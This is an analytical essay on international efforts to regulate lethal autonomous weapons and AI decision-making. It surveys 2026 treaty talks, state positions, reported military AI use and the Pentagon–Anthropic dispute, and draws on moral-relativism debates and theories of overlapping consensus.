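A treaty came closer to negotiation when members of the weapons convention held their review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. In September, nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text describing lethal autonomous weapons, Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states had by then called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, up from the 42 on whose behalf Brazil had spoken a year earlier.

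Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. All seven hold competitive elections, and none is among the fifteen largest military spenders. Democracies therefore led the effort, but support extended well beyond them. In September, Algeria, which Freedom House rates Not Free, had asked for binding rules on behalf of the African states.

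About 100 countries wanted regulation, and Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as the main opponents. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC wanted a binding one within a year. The conference gave government experts a mandate to produce an instrument within two years and to recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open".

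Russia resisted most, partly for reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons. It held up the first day with objections to the agenda, and according to Excélsior, it had started a procedural fight to stop the European Union from using the conference to denounce the war in Ukraine. Diplomats told reporters that the Russians were acting in bad faith, whereas the American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept, even though they opposed a binding treaty. A Russian "no" in a forum that works by consensus can therefore reflect a view about weapons, the war, or both.

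Some governments also took unexpected positions, according to press accounts. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* cites a Guardian report that China, Iran and Ukraine expressed support for a new protocol or were open to one. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye reportedly opposed new binding law and argued for a non-binding agreement.

If this is right, it reverses the dependence claim, since two autocracies were readier to accept a protocol than five established democracies. But the report is second-hand and not entirely consistent, because it also lists European and NATO states in general among those open to a protocol, which would include Britain, France and Germany. France had joined about fifty countries in October in calling human control over the use of force "urgent", but a government can want human control without wanting a court or a treaty body to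 enforce it.

The report would also change how to interpret the strong democracies' votes in New York. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea supported the 2024 resolution, and none of them voted against or abstained in 2025. If they then resisted binding rules in Geneva, the rules they will accept are closer to those China will accept than their voting records suggest.

### What China would ban

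China's openness is easier to understand once one knows what it proposes to ban. In April 2018 it told the Geneva expert group that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. In working papers of 2018 and 2022 it described the weapons it had in mind, which the later paper calls "unacceptable". They have five characteristics:

- they are lethal;
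- they act without human intervention throughout the whole task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill regardless of conditions and targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and develop in ways that exceed human expectations.

The 2022 paper says there may be further characteristics, but it is usually read to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five. Highly autonomous weapons are acceptable if they remain under human control, including a person's ability to suspend them at any time.

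China's definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons probably doesn't cover a drone that soldiers send over a front line to attack anyone carrying a rifle, provided that its target profile excludes people without rifles, its software is fixed, and an officer can recall it by radio. Such a drone is lethal and selects its targets without human help, so no human decides that a particular person should die. But it does not kill regardless of target, and it does not evolve. It is less clear how the definition applies when the enemy jams the radio link. Hardly any general would want a weapon that the definition does forbid, because an indiscriminate machine that nobody can switch off is a danger to its owner.

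China would give up almost nothing under a ban of this kind, and its diplomats could present it as a supporter of arms control. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China maintains a calculated ambiguity, saying it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". That helps explain how China can abstain on every resolution and still sound open to a protocol.

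China's definition also fits the Communist Party's principle that officials must command all force. A weapon that cannot be stopped, or that changes in ways its makers did not expect, is outside the Party's command, while one that kills exactly the sort of person an officer told it to kill is still under it. China would therefore support nearly the same ban whether it acted from interest or principle, and the wording alone cannot show which motivated the drafters. The exemption for development makes interest slightly more likely, because it lets China keep pace with its rivals while condemning what they might do.

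### What a vote costs

According to the strategic explanation, moral conviction has little to do with any of this:

1. Governments support rules that restrain their rivals more than themselves.
2. Most states cannot build advanced autonomous weapons, so a ban would mainly restrain stronger states.
3. Voting for a resolution is nearly free, because it binds nobody.
4. Most states will therefore vote for rules, whatever their publics or traditions believe.

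Premise 3 is hard to deny. When the United States voted yes in 2024, the Pentagon was running Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within about two years, and the vote did not slow it down. A vote against is more revealing than a vote for, since a government that opposes 163 others damages its reputation at least a little. The Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) makes the familiar comparison with nuclear weapons, which countries that have them are reluctant to give up. North Korea, one of the five opponents in October, boasted of a new AI-enabled torpedo system shortly before the Geneva conference.

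Premise 2 is more doubtful, because autonomous weapons need not be expensive. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told KPBS that some are easy to buy or even to make. A small country next to a large one might gain more from ten thousand cheap drones than from a treaty its neighbour may ignore. If so, weakness gives a government a reason to oppose a ban as well as to want one. Weakness therefore doesn't explain Zimbabwe's yes vote or Estonia's abstention unless we can say in advance which way it will push each government.

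A government that votes against rules may still accept the moral idea behind them. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. France, Britain and the United States voted no, alongside Russia, North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Yet in 2022 the three Western powers had promised the other members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty to keep humans in control of decisions to use these weapons. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons, and such states may resent other countries telling them how to manage their weapons, even when they agree with what is asked.

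Commitments that require a state to give something up are better evidence, and the record gives little reason to expect democracies to keep them under threat. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland had all joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. In 2025, with Russia's army fighting in Ukraine, all five decided to leave it. They were still liberal democracies, but they now judged the danger to be greater.

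None of this shows that governments are insincere. A weak state would be expected to vote yes whether its motive was strategic or moral, so the 45 yes votes from unfree governments don't show which motive they had. Egypt, which Freedom House rates Not Free, told the Assembly's committee in 2023 that it had a moral objection to algorithms controlling decisions to kill. Its diplomats may have meant it, or they may have picked the argument they thought other countries would accept most widely, as diplomats from democracies do. Either way, an autocracy was willing to state the objection as its own, which it would be unlikely to do if the objection made sense only to liberals.

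### What armies do

Military practice is harder to observe than diplomatic votes, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists, leaks or enemies. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had spoken to six intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it had scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects early in the war. An officer might spend about twenty seconds on a name before approving an attack, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

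At twenty seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the account is accurate, human approval was clearly nominal. The Israeli army denied the account, saying that it used no AI system to identify terrorists, that its databases were only tools, and that analysts examined each target independently.

The Russian case involves a weapon that may make life-and-death decisions without human approval. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone navigates by comparing its camera images with stored images of the ground, so jamming satellite signals does not stop it. The Ukrainians said it runs on a small computer built around an American chip. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound sinister, and a drone's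 ability to choose a target does not prove that its operators let it do so in every attack.

Israel's reported practice kept a human in the procedure but removed most of what makes human control meaningful, and Russia's may have removed the human. These two cases therefore don't support the view that democracies are careful and autocracies reckless. The clearest difference between them is how the facts came out. Israeli officers described Lavender to Israeli reporters, who published what they heard, while information about the V2U came from the army it was attacking. Meanwhile, the scale of AI-assisted war is growing. Antena 3 reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of its war there, with AI helping to find them.

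### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree.

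Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage American systems. Within hours, its rival OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that OpenAI said included similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

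The Pentagon said it did not want to build autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based his objection on reliability rather than on opposition to AI authority itself. He wrote that today's models were not dependable enough for such weapons, but that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help make the technology more reliable. Better software would answer his objection, as it would the retired colonel's.

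The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should set the limit. The Pentagon argued that a private supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not forbid autonomous weapons, so allowing "all lawful purposes" leaves the government free to move towards them. Government by consent, one of the four liberal commitments, arguably favours the Pentagon because it, unlike Anthropic, answers to an elected president. A company's freedom to decline work it thinks dangerous and to criticise the government without punishment favours Anthropic. People who accept every liberal value can therefore still disagree about who may prohibit machines from killing.

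The dispute also shows that liberal institutions allow a company to refuse the army in public, sue the government and win at least a temporary order from a judge. A Chinese firm that tried this with the People's Liberation Army would risk far more than a contract, so the lack of any known case is very weak evidence about what Chinese engineers think.

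## Whether disagreement between cultures would weaken the objection

Polls, court rules and UN votes are evidence of what people and governments think about AI authority. They cannot settle whether AI authority is wrong, since whole societies have believed false things. They also cannot settle whether those who object may force everyone else to comply. Even someone certain that AI judges are wrong could oppose interfering in how a foreign country runs its courts.

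### Relativism and realism

Relativists can make claims about any of these questions. *Cultural and Moral Relativism*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science, follows the American philosopher Richard Brandt in distinguishing these claims.

Descriptive relativism holds that societies' moral beliefs differ deeply and that these differences matter more than the agreements. Anthropologists and pollsters can test this claim.

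Metaethical relativism holds that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to the standards of some group. Driving on the left is legal in Britain and illegal in France, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is *really* illegal, apart from any country's laws. A metaethical relativist thinks the same of "AI must not sentence people". It could be true for Brazilians and false for their neighbours without anyone being mistaken.

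Moral realists reject this because they think some moral judgements are true whatever anybody believes, just as smoking caused cancer before any doctor suspected it. If "AI must not sentence people" is one of these judgements, it is true even in a country where nobody believes it.

Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines normative relativism as the doctrine that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people whose morality differs from one's own.

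According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), philosophers generally agree that even deep disagreement between societies would not by itself show that moral truth is relative. Someone can therefore accept that societies disagree deeply about morality and still reject the claim that moral truth is relative.

### Mackie's argument from disagreement

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who concluded in 1977 that there are no objective moral facts at all. Applied to AI authority, it goes roughly like this:

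1. Societies disagree about whether AI may decide to kill or imprison people.
2. The best explanation is that people's views reflect the way of life they take part in, not that some people see a moral fact that others see badly.
3. If there were such a fact, people could discover it, and those in a good position to judge would come to agree.
4. Even people in a good position to judge do not agree.
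5. There is therefore no objective fact about whether AI may decide.

Mackie's example was monogamy. He thought people approve of it because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. Similarly, a judge who has drafted her rulings with software for ten years may approve of the software because she is used to it.

Premises 3 and 4 are additions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that Mackie's explanation in terms of ways of life is compatible with there being moral facts. For example, a child believes that seven and five make twelve because her teacher told her so, which is true. The conclusion follows from the explanation only if we assume that moral facts would be discoverable and that people would have discovered them by now.

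Mackie's argument is a poor defense for a government that wants AI courts, because it applies to every moral claim, including those in favor of AI courts. If there are no moral facts, it isn't a fact that using AI judges is wrong, but it also isn't a fact that they are fairer than human judges, or that murder is wrong.

There is also less evidence for premise 1 than one might expect. People in all nine countries that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed leaned the same way on the general rule. The popes disagree more clearly with the Iranian jurists who might accept a sufficiently human AI judge.

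### Beliefs about machines and officials

Realists reply that many moral disagreements are about facts. Suppose one person thinks that AI judges convict innocent people more often than human judges do, and another thinks the reverse. They disagree about AI judges, but both want fewer innocent people in prison. If they had the same figures, they might agree.

This probably explains much of the disagreement about AI, since people in all four countries in the drone experiment responded similarly to information about targeting risks. Beliefs about officials matter just as much, because someone who has never met an honest judge is comparing AI with a different kind of judge than someone who has.

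But this reply does not work for every moral disagreement. *Descriptive relativism* (Wong, 1998) gives the relativist's answer that the reply cannot explain disputes such as whether to sacrifice an innocent person for the sake of a hundred others. Mackie's argument therefore has to rest on disagreements that would remain even if both sides knew all the relevant facts.

Brandt looked among the Hopi people of the American Southwest for a moral disagreement that didn't come from different beliefs about the facts. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that they seldom lived long, and an informant told him that nobody objected. Brandt checked whether the Hopi thought that birds felt no pain, or that birds would be rewarded in an afterlife for their suffering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, he found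 no such belief and concluded in 1954 that the Hopi and white Americans simply had different attitudes.

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams doubts that anyone can establish that two cultures really disagree about a moral question. She argues that what people do and say has a meaning specific to their culture, so an outsider cannot be certain that both sides are talking about the same thing. If she is right, apparent agreement is no more certain, as the diplomats' different readings of "human control" suggest. A pollster can reduce the problem by describing a particular case instead of asking about a principle, but probably cannot remove it.

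The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias think careful studies can identify disagreements that more facts would not remove. They draw on an experiment in which psychologists sent American employers a letter from an invented job applicant. The applicant had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones, but not when the applicant had stolen a car instead. Doris and Plakias doubt that more facts would resolve this disagreement. Both groups live in the same country, so a difference in political system cannot explain it.

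Another example of disagreement between cultures is closer to the subject of AI. Researchers told Chinese students and American students of European descent about a town where a murder would set off deadly riots unless the authorities punished someone at once. The authorities did not know who the murderer was, so they framed an innocent man. Fitzpatrick (2014) reports in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* that the Americans tended to call this wrong and the Chinese tended to call it right, although both groups gave similar answers about how much the man and the rioters' victims would suffer.

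The data were unpublished, and students are not representative of their countries. Fitzpatrick also sees some agreement beneath the difference, because the Chinese students tended to hold the townspeople responsible for the innocent man's punishment. This suggests that they cared about his liberty too but weighed it differently against public order. He adds that most moral judgements are quick intuitions, and that people might agree more if they examined theirs and tried to make them consistent. But realists can always say this, so it will not persuade anyone who has seen philosophers still disagree after decades of reflection.

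Even if the students' disagreement would survive full information, it is about what the authorities may do to a man, not who or what may decide it. Someone could think it right to sacrifice him and still insist that a magistrate make the decision and live with having made it. The provincial official, who puts the community above the individual, might hold this view.

In a 2016 study of ten societies, Barrett and colleagues found that intent made a big difference to how people judged someone who did harm in some societies, including both Western ones, but little or none in others. Where intent matters less, the argument that a machine cannot act for the right reasons may carry less weight. Abarbanell and Hauser found in 2010 that rural Mayans in Mexico did not judge causing harm to be worse than letting the same harm happen, whereas nearby urban Mayans and Western internet users did. The rural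 Mayans might see little difference between an officer who orders a strike and one who watches an AI launch it and does not stop it. Neither study asked about AI, so both conclusions are guesses, but the findings suggest that people could disagree about the grounds for the objection for reasons unrelated to liberal democracy.

### Agreement as evidence

If disagreement counts against a moral claim, agreement should presumably count in its favour. Some moral realists argue this way, and the philosopher Michael Smith cites slavery, which people once fiercely disputed and now mostly do not. By this reasoning, Catholics, Muslims, Confucians and Chinese judges would be unlikely to reach the same verdict about AI unless it was at least partly right.

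Agreement between cultures is stronger evidence for the objection if they reached it independently. Suppose six traditions each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no moral question, and yes and no start out equally likely. If all six independently answer no, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of no by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). The odds become about 11 to 1, which is a probability of 92%. If five of them copied the sixth, the probability is only 60%. These figures are invented for illustration, and nobody knows how reliable a moral tradition is.

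The real traditions are partly independent of one another. Mencius could not have drawn on papal teaching, but the people who now apply his ideas to algorithms may have read it. Several influences could also lead people in every culture to the same verdict, whether or not it is true.

Stories about robots do not explain why some countries object more than others, but they could still explain opposition that countries share. If nearly everyone has seen *The Terminator* or something like it, such films would raise opposition everywhere, and comparing countries would not reveal the effect.

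The objection may also come from fear of novelty. If so, opposition should fade as people get used to AI. The finding that older people are more often opposed fits this explanation. But fading opposition would be hard to interpret, because people can also get used to things that are wrong.

Self-interest may also contribute to the authorities' opposition. Popes, jurists and supreme court justices all judge as part of their work, so a ruling that only humans may judge protects their position. This doesn't apply to ordinary people who answer surveys, few of whom are judges.

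A common cause of this kind would mean that the number of people who share the objection adds little support for it, though the objection could still be true. Some shared instincts are reliable. People everywhere are disgusted by rotten meat, which is dangerous. A shared unease about giving the power to kill to something that nobody can shame or frighten might also be a sound instinct.

Sauer (2019) reverses this argument in *The Argument from Agreement*. He argues that if moral facts existed independently of our minds, we should expect a lot of moral disagreement, and that because we find little, there are probably no such facts. On this view, universal opposition to AI authority would be evidence about human beings and not about a moral truth. Realists can answer that agreement is unsurprising where a truth is easy to see, as with the badness of pain, but it is doubtful that the truth about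 AI judges is that obvious.

### Where a value comes from

To find out whether a belief is true, one has to look at the reasons for it, not at where people first thought of them. Even if historians established that the duty to give a prisoner reasons was a modern European invention, a government would not be justified in dismissing it as a European custom with no claim on anyone else. The numerals that most of the world uses came from India, but sums done with them are correct everywhere. Similarly, a general in any country can check whether an army of drones would make it easier for a ruler to shoot protesters, no matter who first raised the worry.

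Thinking about where a moral belief came from can still make a person less confident in it. A Danish judge may think that if she had grown up in the provincial official's family, equally clever and careful, she would now believe that courts should follow the ruler's instructions. Her way of forming moral beliefs could then easily have led her to the opposite view, and some philosophers think that a belief formed in such a way is not knowledge even if it is true. This ought to trouble her, but it ought to trouble the official too. He would have been a liberal if he had grown up in Denmark, so the doubt gives neither of them a reason to adopt the other's view.

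A relativist has a better answer, which does not depend on origins. Anyone who doubts a sum can check it by counting pebbles, but no comparable check would show the official that he owes the prisoner reasons. Every argument a liberal offers him relies on a premise he rejects, and he rejects it without getting the facts wrong or contradicting himself. If no reasonable and well-informed person has to accept the premise, it is hard to see what it means to call it true for everyone.

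David Wong's "pluralistic relativism" is the most careful version of this view. He holds that there is more than one true morality, but that human nature rules out many candidates, because any true morality has to help people cooperate and flourish. A morality centred on individual rights and one centred on family and community could both qualify. Random killing of villagers by a machine would presumably be wrong under every true morality, since nobody can flourish under it. A thief's right to explain himself to a human being might depend on the society. Part of the objection would then be universal and part local, so it would be much more than a Western idea but less universal than campaigners want.

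Relativists also have to say whose standards count. Xu Zhangrun attacked "big data totalitarianism" from inside China. If moral truth is whatever Chinese society accepts, he was wrong simply because he was outnumbered or overruled, which can't be right. A relativist can reply that moral truth is what reasonable and well-informed members of a society would accept. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why only its members should count, and not every reasonable and well-informed person.

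### Two countries with corrupt courts

In two hypothetical countries, judges sell their verdicts. One country has free elections, newspapers that report the bribes and a constitution that guarantees a fair hearing. The other is a one-party state. In both, 70% of people say they would rather have a program than a judge decide whether they go to prison.

The objection is a minority view in both countries. Their identical figures count against the idea that opposition rises with attachment to liberal values, and suggest that it depends on the state of the courts. Replacing the judges in both countries with honest ones would test this. If support for the program then dropped to 20% in each, it would show that people had been rejecting their particular judges rather than the principle that humans should judge, and their views would not support Mackie's argument. If support dropped only in the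 liberal country, the two countries might have a moral disagreement that more facts would not resolve, or people under the one-party state might not believe that the new judges were honest.

The original 70% preferred a program to a crook, but that also doesn't show that AI authority is acceptable. A person can have that preference and still think that neither should have the power to imprison anyone.

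Relativism doesn't make the majority view in the poll morally right either, because a society can be mistaken about what its own deepest standards require. The liberal country's constitution guarantees a hearing. If a program cannot give one, AI sentencing is wrong by that country's own standards, even though most citizens want it. In the one-party state, the ruling principle may be that only an official under the party's discipline can pass sentence. AI sentencing would then be wrong there too, but for a reason unrelated to the defendant.

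Suppose that foreign governments could stop both programs by refusing to supply the software. Wong once proposed that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. This is close to the liberal duty to justify coercion, so it restrains liberals more than it restrains the official. Wong's condition would be hard to meet in either country, because refusing the software would send defendants back to judges who take bribes.

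The poll gives the foreigners a stronger reason not to interfere in the liberal country, where people can say what they think and vote the program out if they change their minds. In the one-party state, some of the 70% may have been afraid to answer honestly, and a prisoner who comes to regret his answer can do nothing about it. The type of regime therefore affects how much the foreigners should defer to the poll, but not whether the program is wrong.

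Such a poll would matter even less for weapons. Citizens can accept the risk of a bad court sentence for themselves, but they cannot accept the risk of a drone attack on behalf of people across the border. The neighbouring state can demand limits on those drones to protect its own people without claiming that its morality is the only true one.

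## What states can agree on when their reasons differ

A state that wants limits on its neighbour's drones needs the neighbour to agree, and the neighbour will agree only for its own reasons. Political philosophers have several accounts of how people can agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. These accounts differ on how much the parties must have in common, and therefore on whether an autocracy can join such an agreement.

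### Rawls, Taylor and Sunstein

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how Catholics, Muslims and atheists in a single country could support the same liberal constitution when none of them will ever accept the others' view of life. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which all citizens endorse the same political principles for moral reasons drawn from their own religion or philosophy. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that the parties keep only while neither is strong enough to break it. For example, a believer who thinks forced worship is worthless will still support religious freedom after his church wins a majority, whereas one who supported it only to protect a small church would have no reason to continue.

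A closed autocracy cannot join that consensus, because it is a consensus on a liberal constitution. Rawls set a less demanding standard for relations between countries in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagined a Muslim country called Kazanistan, where only Muslims may hold high office. It does not attack its neighbours, it tolerates other religions, and its rulers consult representatives of every group and answer their objections. Rawls called such a country "decent" and argued that liberal countries should treat it as an equal. To be decent, a country must also respect a short list of human rights, including life, freedom from slavery and similar treatment of similar cases.

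The provincial official's country would fail this test, since its courts follow the ruler's instructions and its prisoners get no reasons. It is less clear whether Kazanistan could use AI judges. A program can treat similar cases similarly, probably better than most magistrates do. But Rawls also required judges and other officials to believe sincerely that the law serves a common idea of justice, and to be willing to defend its orders in public. A program believes nothing, so a country that handed its criminal courts to software would arguably stop being decent. (Rawls was not thinking about machines, and someone could reply that it is enough if the officials who run the program hold the belief.)

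In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that countries could share a norm of conduct without sharing the legal form that enforces it or the deeper beliefs that justify it. One of his examples was Thailand, where reforming Buddhists defended democracy and human rights by appeal to non-harm. The Thai king's moral authority had also served some of the functions that courts serve elsewhere. In May 1992, soldiers shot protesters in Bangkok, the king summoned the prime minister and the protest leader, and the prime minister resigned within days. A revered king might thus protect protesters' lives in place of a constitutional court, but a king can change his mind, and the same king later endorsed a coup.

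An autocracy can accept a norm in Taylor's sense, but it has a harder time meeting his condition that the consensus be unforced. When a government jails people for reading their tradition differently, outsiders have to guess what everyone else there thinks. Censorship also makes it difficult for the parties to understand each other's reasons after they have agreed, as Taylor hoped they would.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, described the least demanding kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges who hold rival theories of law can agree that a particular defendant should win, and can give a modest reason that none of them objects to. People can also agree on an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires, as those who write constitutions often do. Two governments that forbid drones from attacking anyone whom an officer has not confirmed to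 be a combatant have agreed about a case, whatever their reasons, but governments that only endorse "human control" may have agreed about hardly any cases.

Any autocracy can reach the kind of agreement Sunstein describes, since it requires neither decency nor free discussion. But his judges work within one legal system, where a court decides new cases and the losing side obeys. No court has that role for governments that disagree about AI, so each government will apply the agreed wording itself, according to its own reasons.

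### How delegates wrote the Universal Declaration

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) is the best-known attempt to reach agreement despite differing reasons. While a United Nations commission was drafting it, UNESCO asked philosophers and public figures from various countries what human rights were based on. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who took part, liked to repeat one participant's explanation of how ideological enemies could agree on a list of rights: "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why".

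The drafters followed this advice when they wrote Article 1. Peng-chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, thought it should mention more than reason, and proposed the Confucian idea of *ren*, or humaneness, which the drafters translated roughly as "conscience". In the autumn of 1948 the draft described people as endowed with reason and conscience "by nature", and Brazil wanted the article to state that God had created human beings in his image. Chang objected to settling theological questions in a text for the whole world. Brazil withdrew its proposal, and the delegates also deleted "by nature". The final article attributes reason and conscience to all human beings without specifying their source.

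Forty-eight states voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and none voted against it. Supporters included Ethiopia, then ruled by an emperor, and China under Chiang Kai-shek. Six communist states, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained. The Saudis objected to the articles on marriage and on the freedom to change one's religion, which conflicted with their own basis for rights.

Leaving out the reasons also meant leaving some cases open. Article 3 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to life. The Soviet delegation wanted it to abolish the death penalty in peacetime, but the majority refused. Countries with and without the death penalty could then vote for the same right, because the article didn't specify whether it protected a convicted murderer from execution.

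The usual account is somewhat simplified. The anthropologist Mark Goodale has found that most of the answers to UNESCO's survey came from Western countries, and that the drafting commission made little use of them. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no delegates. The Declaration was also easier to support because it was not legally binding. Governments took another eighteen years to agree on the two covenants that turned it into treaty law.

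### What governments have agreed about AI

The broadest agreement that mentions AI and life-and-death decisions is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. It states that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." Another paragraph recommends "final human determination" for decisions that are irreversible or hard to reverse, which could include a long prison sentence. The members at the time included Russia, Belarus and North Korea, all of which have since voted against negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel were not members.

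The recommendation is not binding, and "as a rule" allows exceptions without listing any. The same paragraph lets humans hand over control "in limited contexts". The Iranian jurists who might accept a sufficiently human AI judge could endorse the sentence containing "as a rule". The pope could too, though he would want that phrase removed.

The nuclear agreement is far narrower. According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The Chinese summary contained the same point. Neither president signed anything, and the statement didn't define control or provide a way to verify it. But it covered a specific decision, and each side had an obvious reason to mean it, because a machine that mistook a flock of birds for an attack could start a war that destroyed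 both countries.

In Geneva, after days of argument over several terms, the members of the weapons convention adopted a much longer text in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had joined the consensus. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a Korean campaigner who attended the talks, gives one sentence of the text in English. According to that sentence, however a state exercises control, "human beings need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary to ensure compliance" with the laws of war, and they must carry those measures out.

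The text may not commit states to much. Türkiye accepted it on the understanding that its "musts" restate each state's existing obligations and that its references to control create no standard beyond existing law, according to a United Nations transcript. The chair told a later meeting that the differences between states "have not disappeared", according to another United Nations transcript. EJIL: Talk!'s legal commentary on the text, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?".

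The most recent agreement is known mainly from descriptions of it, and no joint text seems to have appeared. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while the Geneva conference was still sitting. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi's reported remarks were more general. He asked for better communication about the risks of AI and for AI always to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump told NBC that the two had agreed guardrails were good (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace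 declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

Bessent's wording contains two different rules. One requires human involvement in *any* military decision, which would forbid sending a drone over a trench to pick its own victims. The other only bars AI from being autonomous in *major* actions, so a general could order an offensive and let machines choose everyone who dies in it. He also phrased it as a ban on launching a major operation without human involvement, which practically every army already satisfies.

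As far as outsiders can tell, none of these agreements is what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which each party supports the same principles for its own moral reasons. The nuclear statement most resembles a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts while it serves each side's interests, though it is unusually stable. Rawls worried about truces that end when one side grows stronger, but a stronger country is still at risk from its own false alarms, so it still has a reason to keep this agreement.

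### A description or a man

Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, named two main disagreements in Geneva: how to define the weapons and how to ensure human control over them. The experts have since agreed on wording for both, but governments can still apply it in opposite ways.

The Geneva description excludes certain weapons that attack a target, or group of targets, already chosen by people. Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway, Bangladesh and the ICRC wanted this exception to cover only a "group of specific targets", but the text reads "the specific group of targets". According to OhmyNews, Pakistan's delegate explained why the word order mattered. If people who match a profile, such as wearing a uniform or carrying a weapon, count as a specific group, then a machine that selects which of them to attack is no longer an autonomous weapon, and no rule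 on autonomous weapons applies to it.

OhmyNews gives the example of a profile for people in khaki tops and rucksacks who carry long objects. A farmer walking home with a wooden-handled tool would match it. Under the understanding the chair put on record, a category like this does not qualify for the exception, so a drone that killed the farmer would be an autonomous weapon. But a government that prefers the looser reading can cite the text itself.

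Which reading a government finds natural depends partly on its reasons. A government that wants officers to command all force will probably say that the officer who writes the profile has chosen the target, and the drone carries out his order. But if its concern is that someone judge whether this particular man may be killed, it will probably say that no one has done so, because no one has looked at the farmer.

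Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on the verbs in the definition. Sari (2026) quotes a common definition, which requires the weapon to "select and engage" targets, and the Geneva chair's version, which requires it to "identify, select, and engage" them. Suppose an analyst studies a trench and marks thirty men as enemy fighters, and a drone then decides which of them to attack, and when. The drone meets the first definition but not the second, because a human identified the targets. A lawyer concerned with the laws of war may be satisfied, since a person has checked that all thirty are lawful targets. Mencius might still object, because some of the men may have thrown down their rifles since the analyst looked.

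### How much control is enough

Governments also disagreed over whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment", and control stayed first. The United States wanted that order, and Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported it. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China wanted judgment first. Egypt's delegate argued that control is meaningful only if someone exercises judgment, and that if control came first, a state might claim to comply because it had fitted a safety device.

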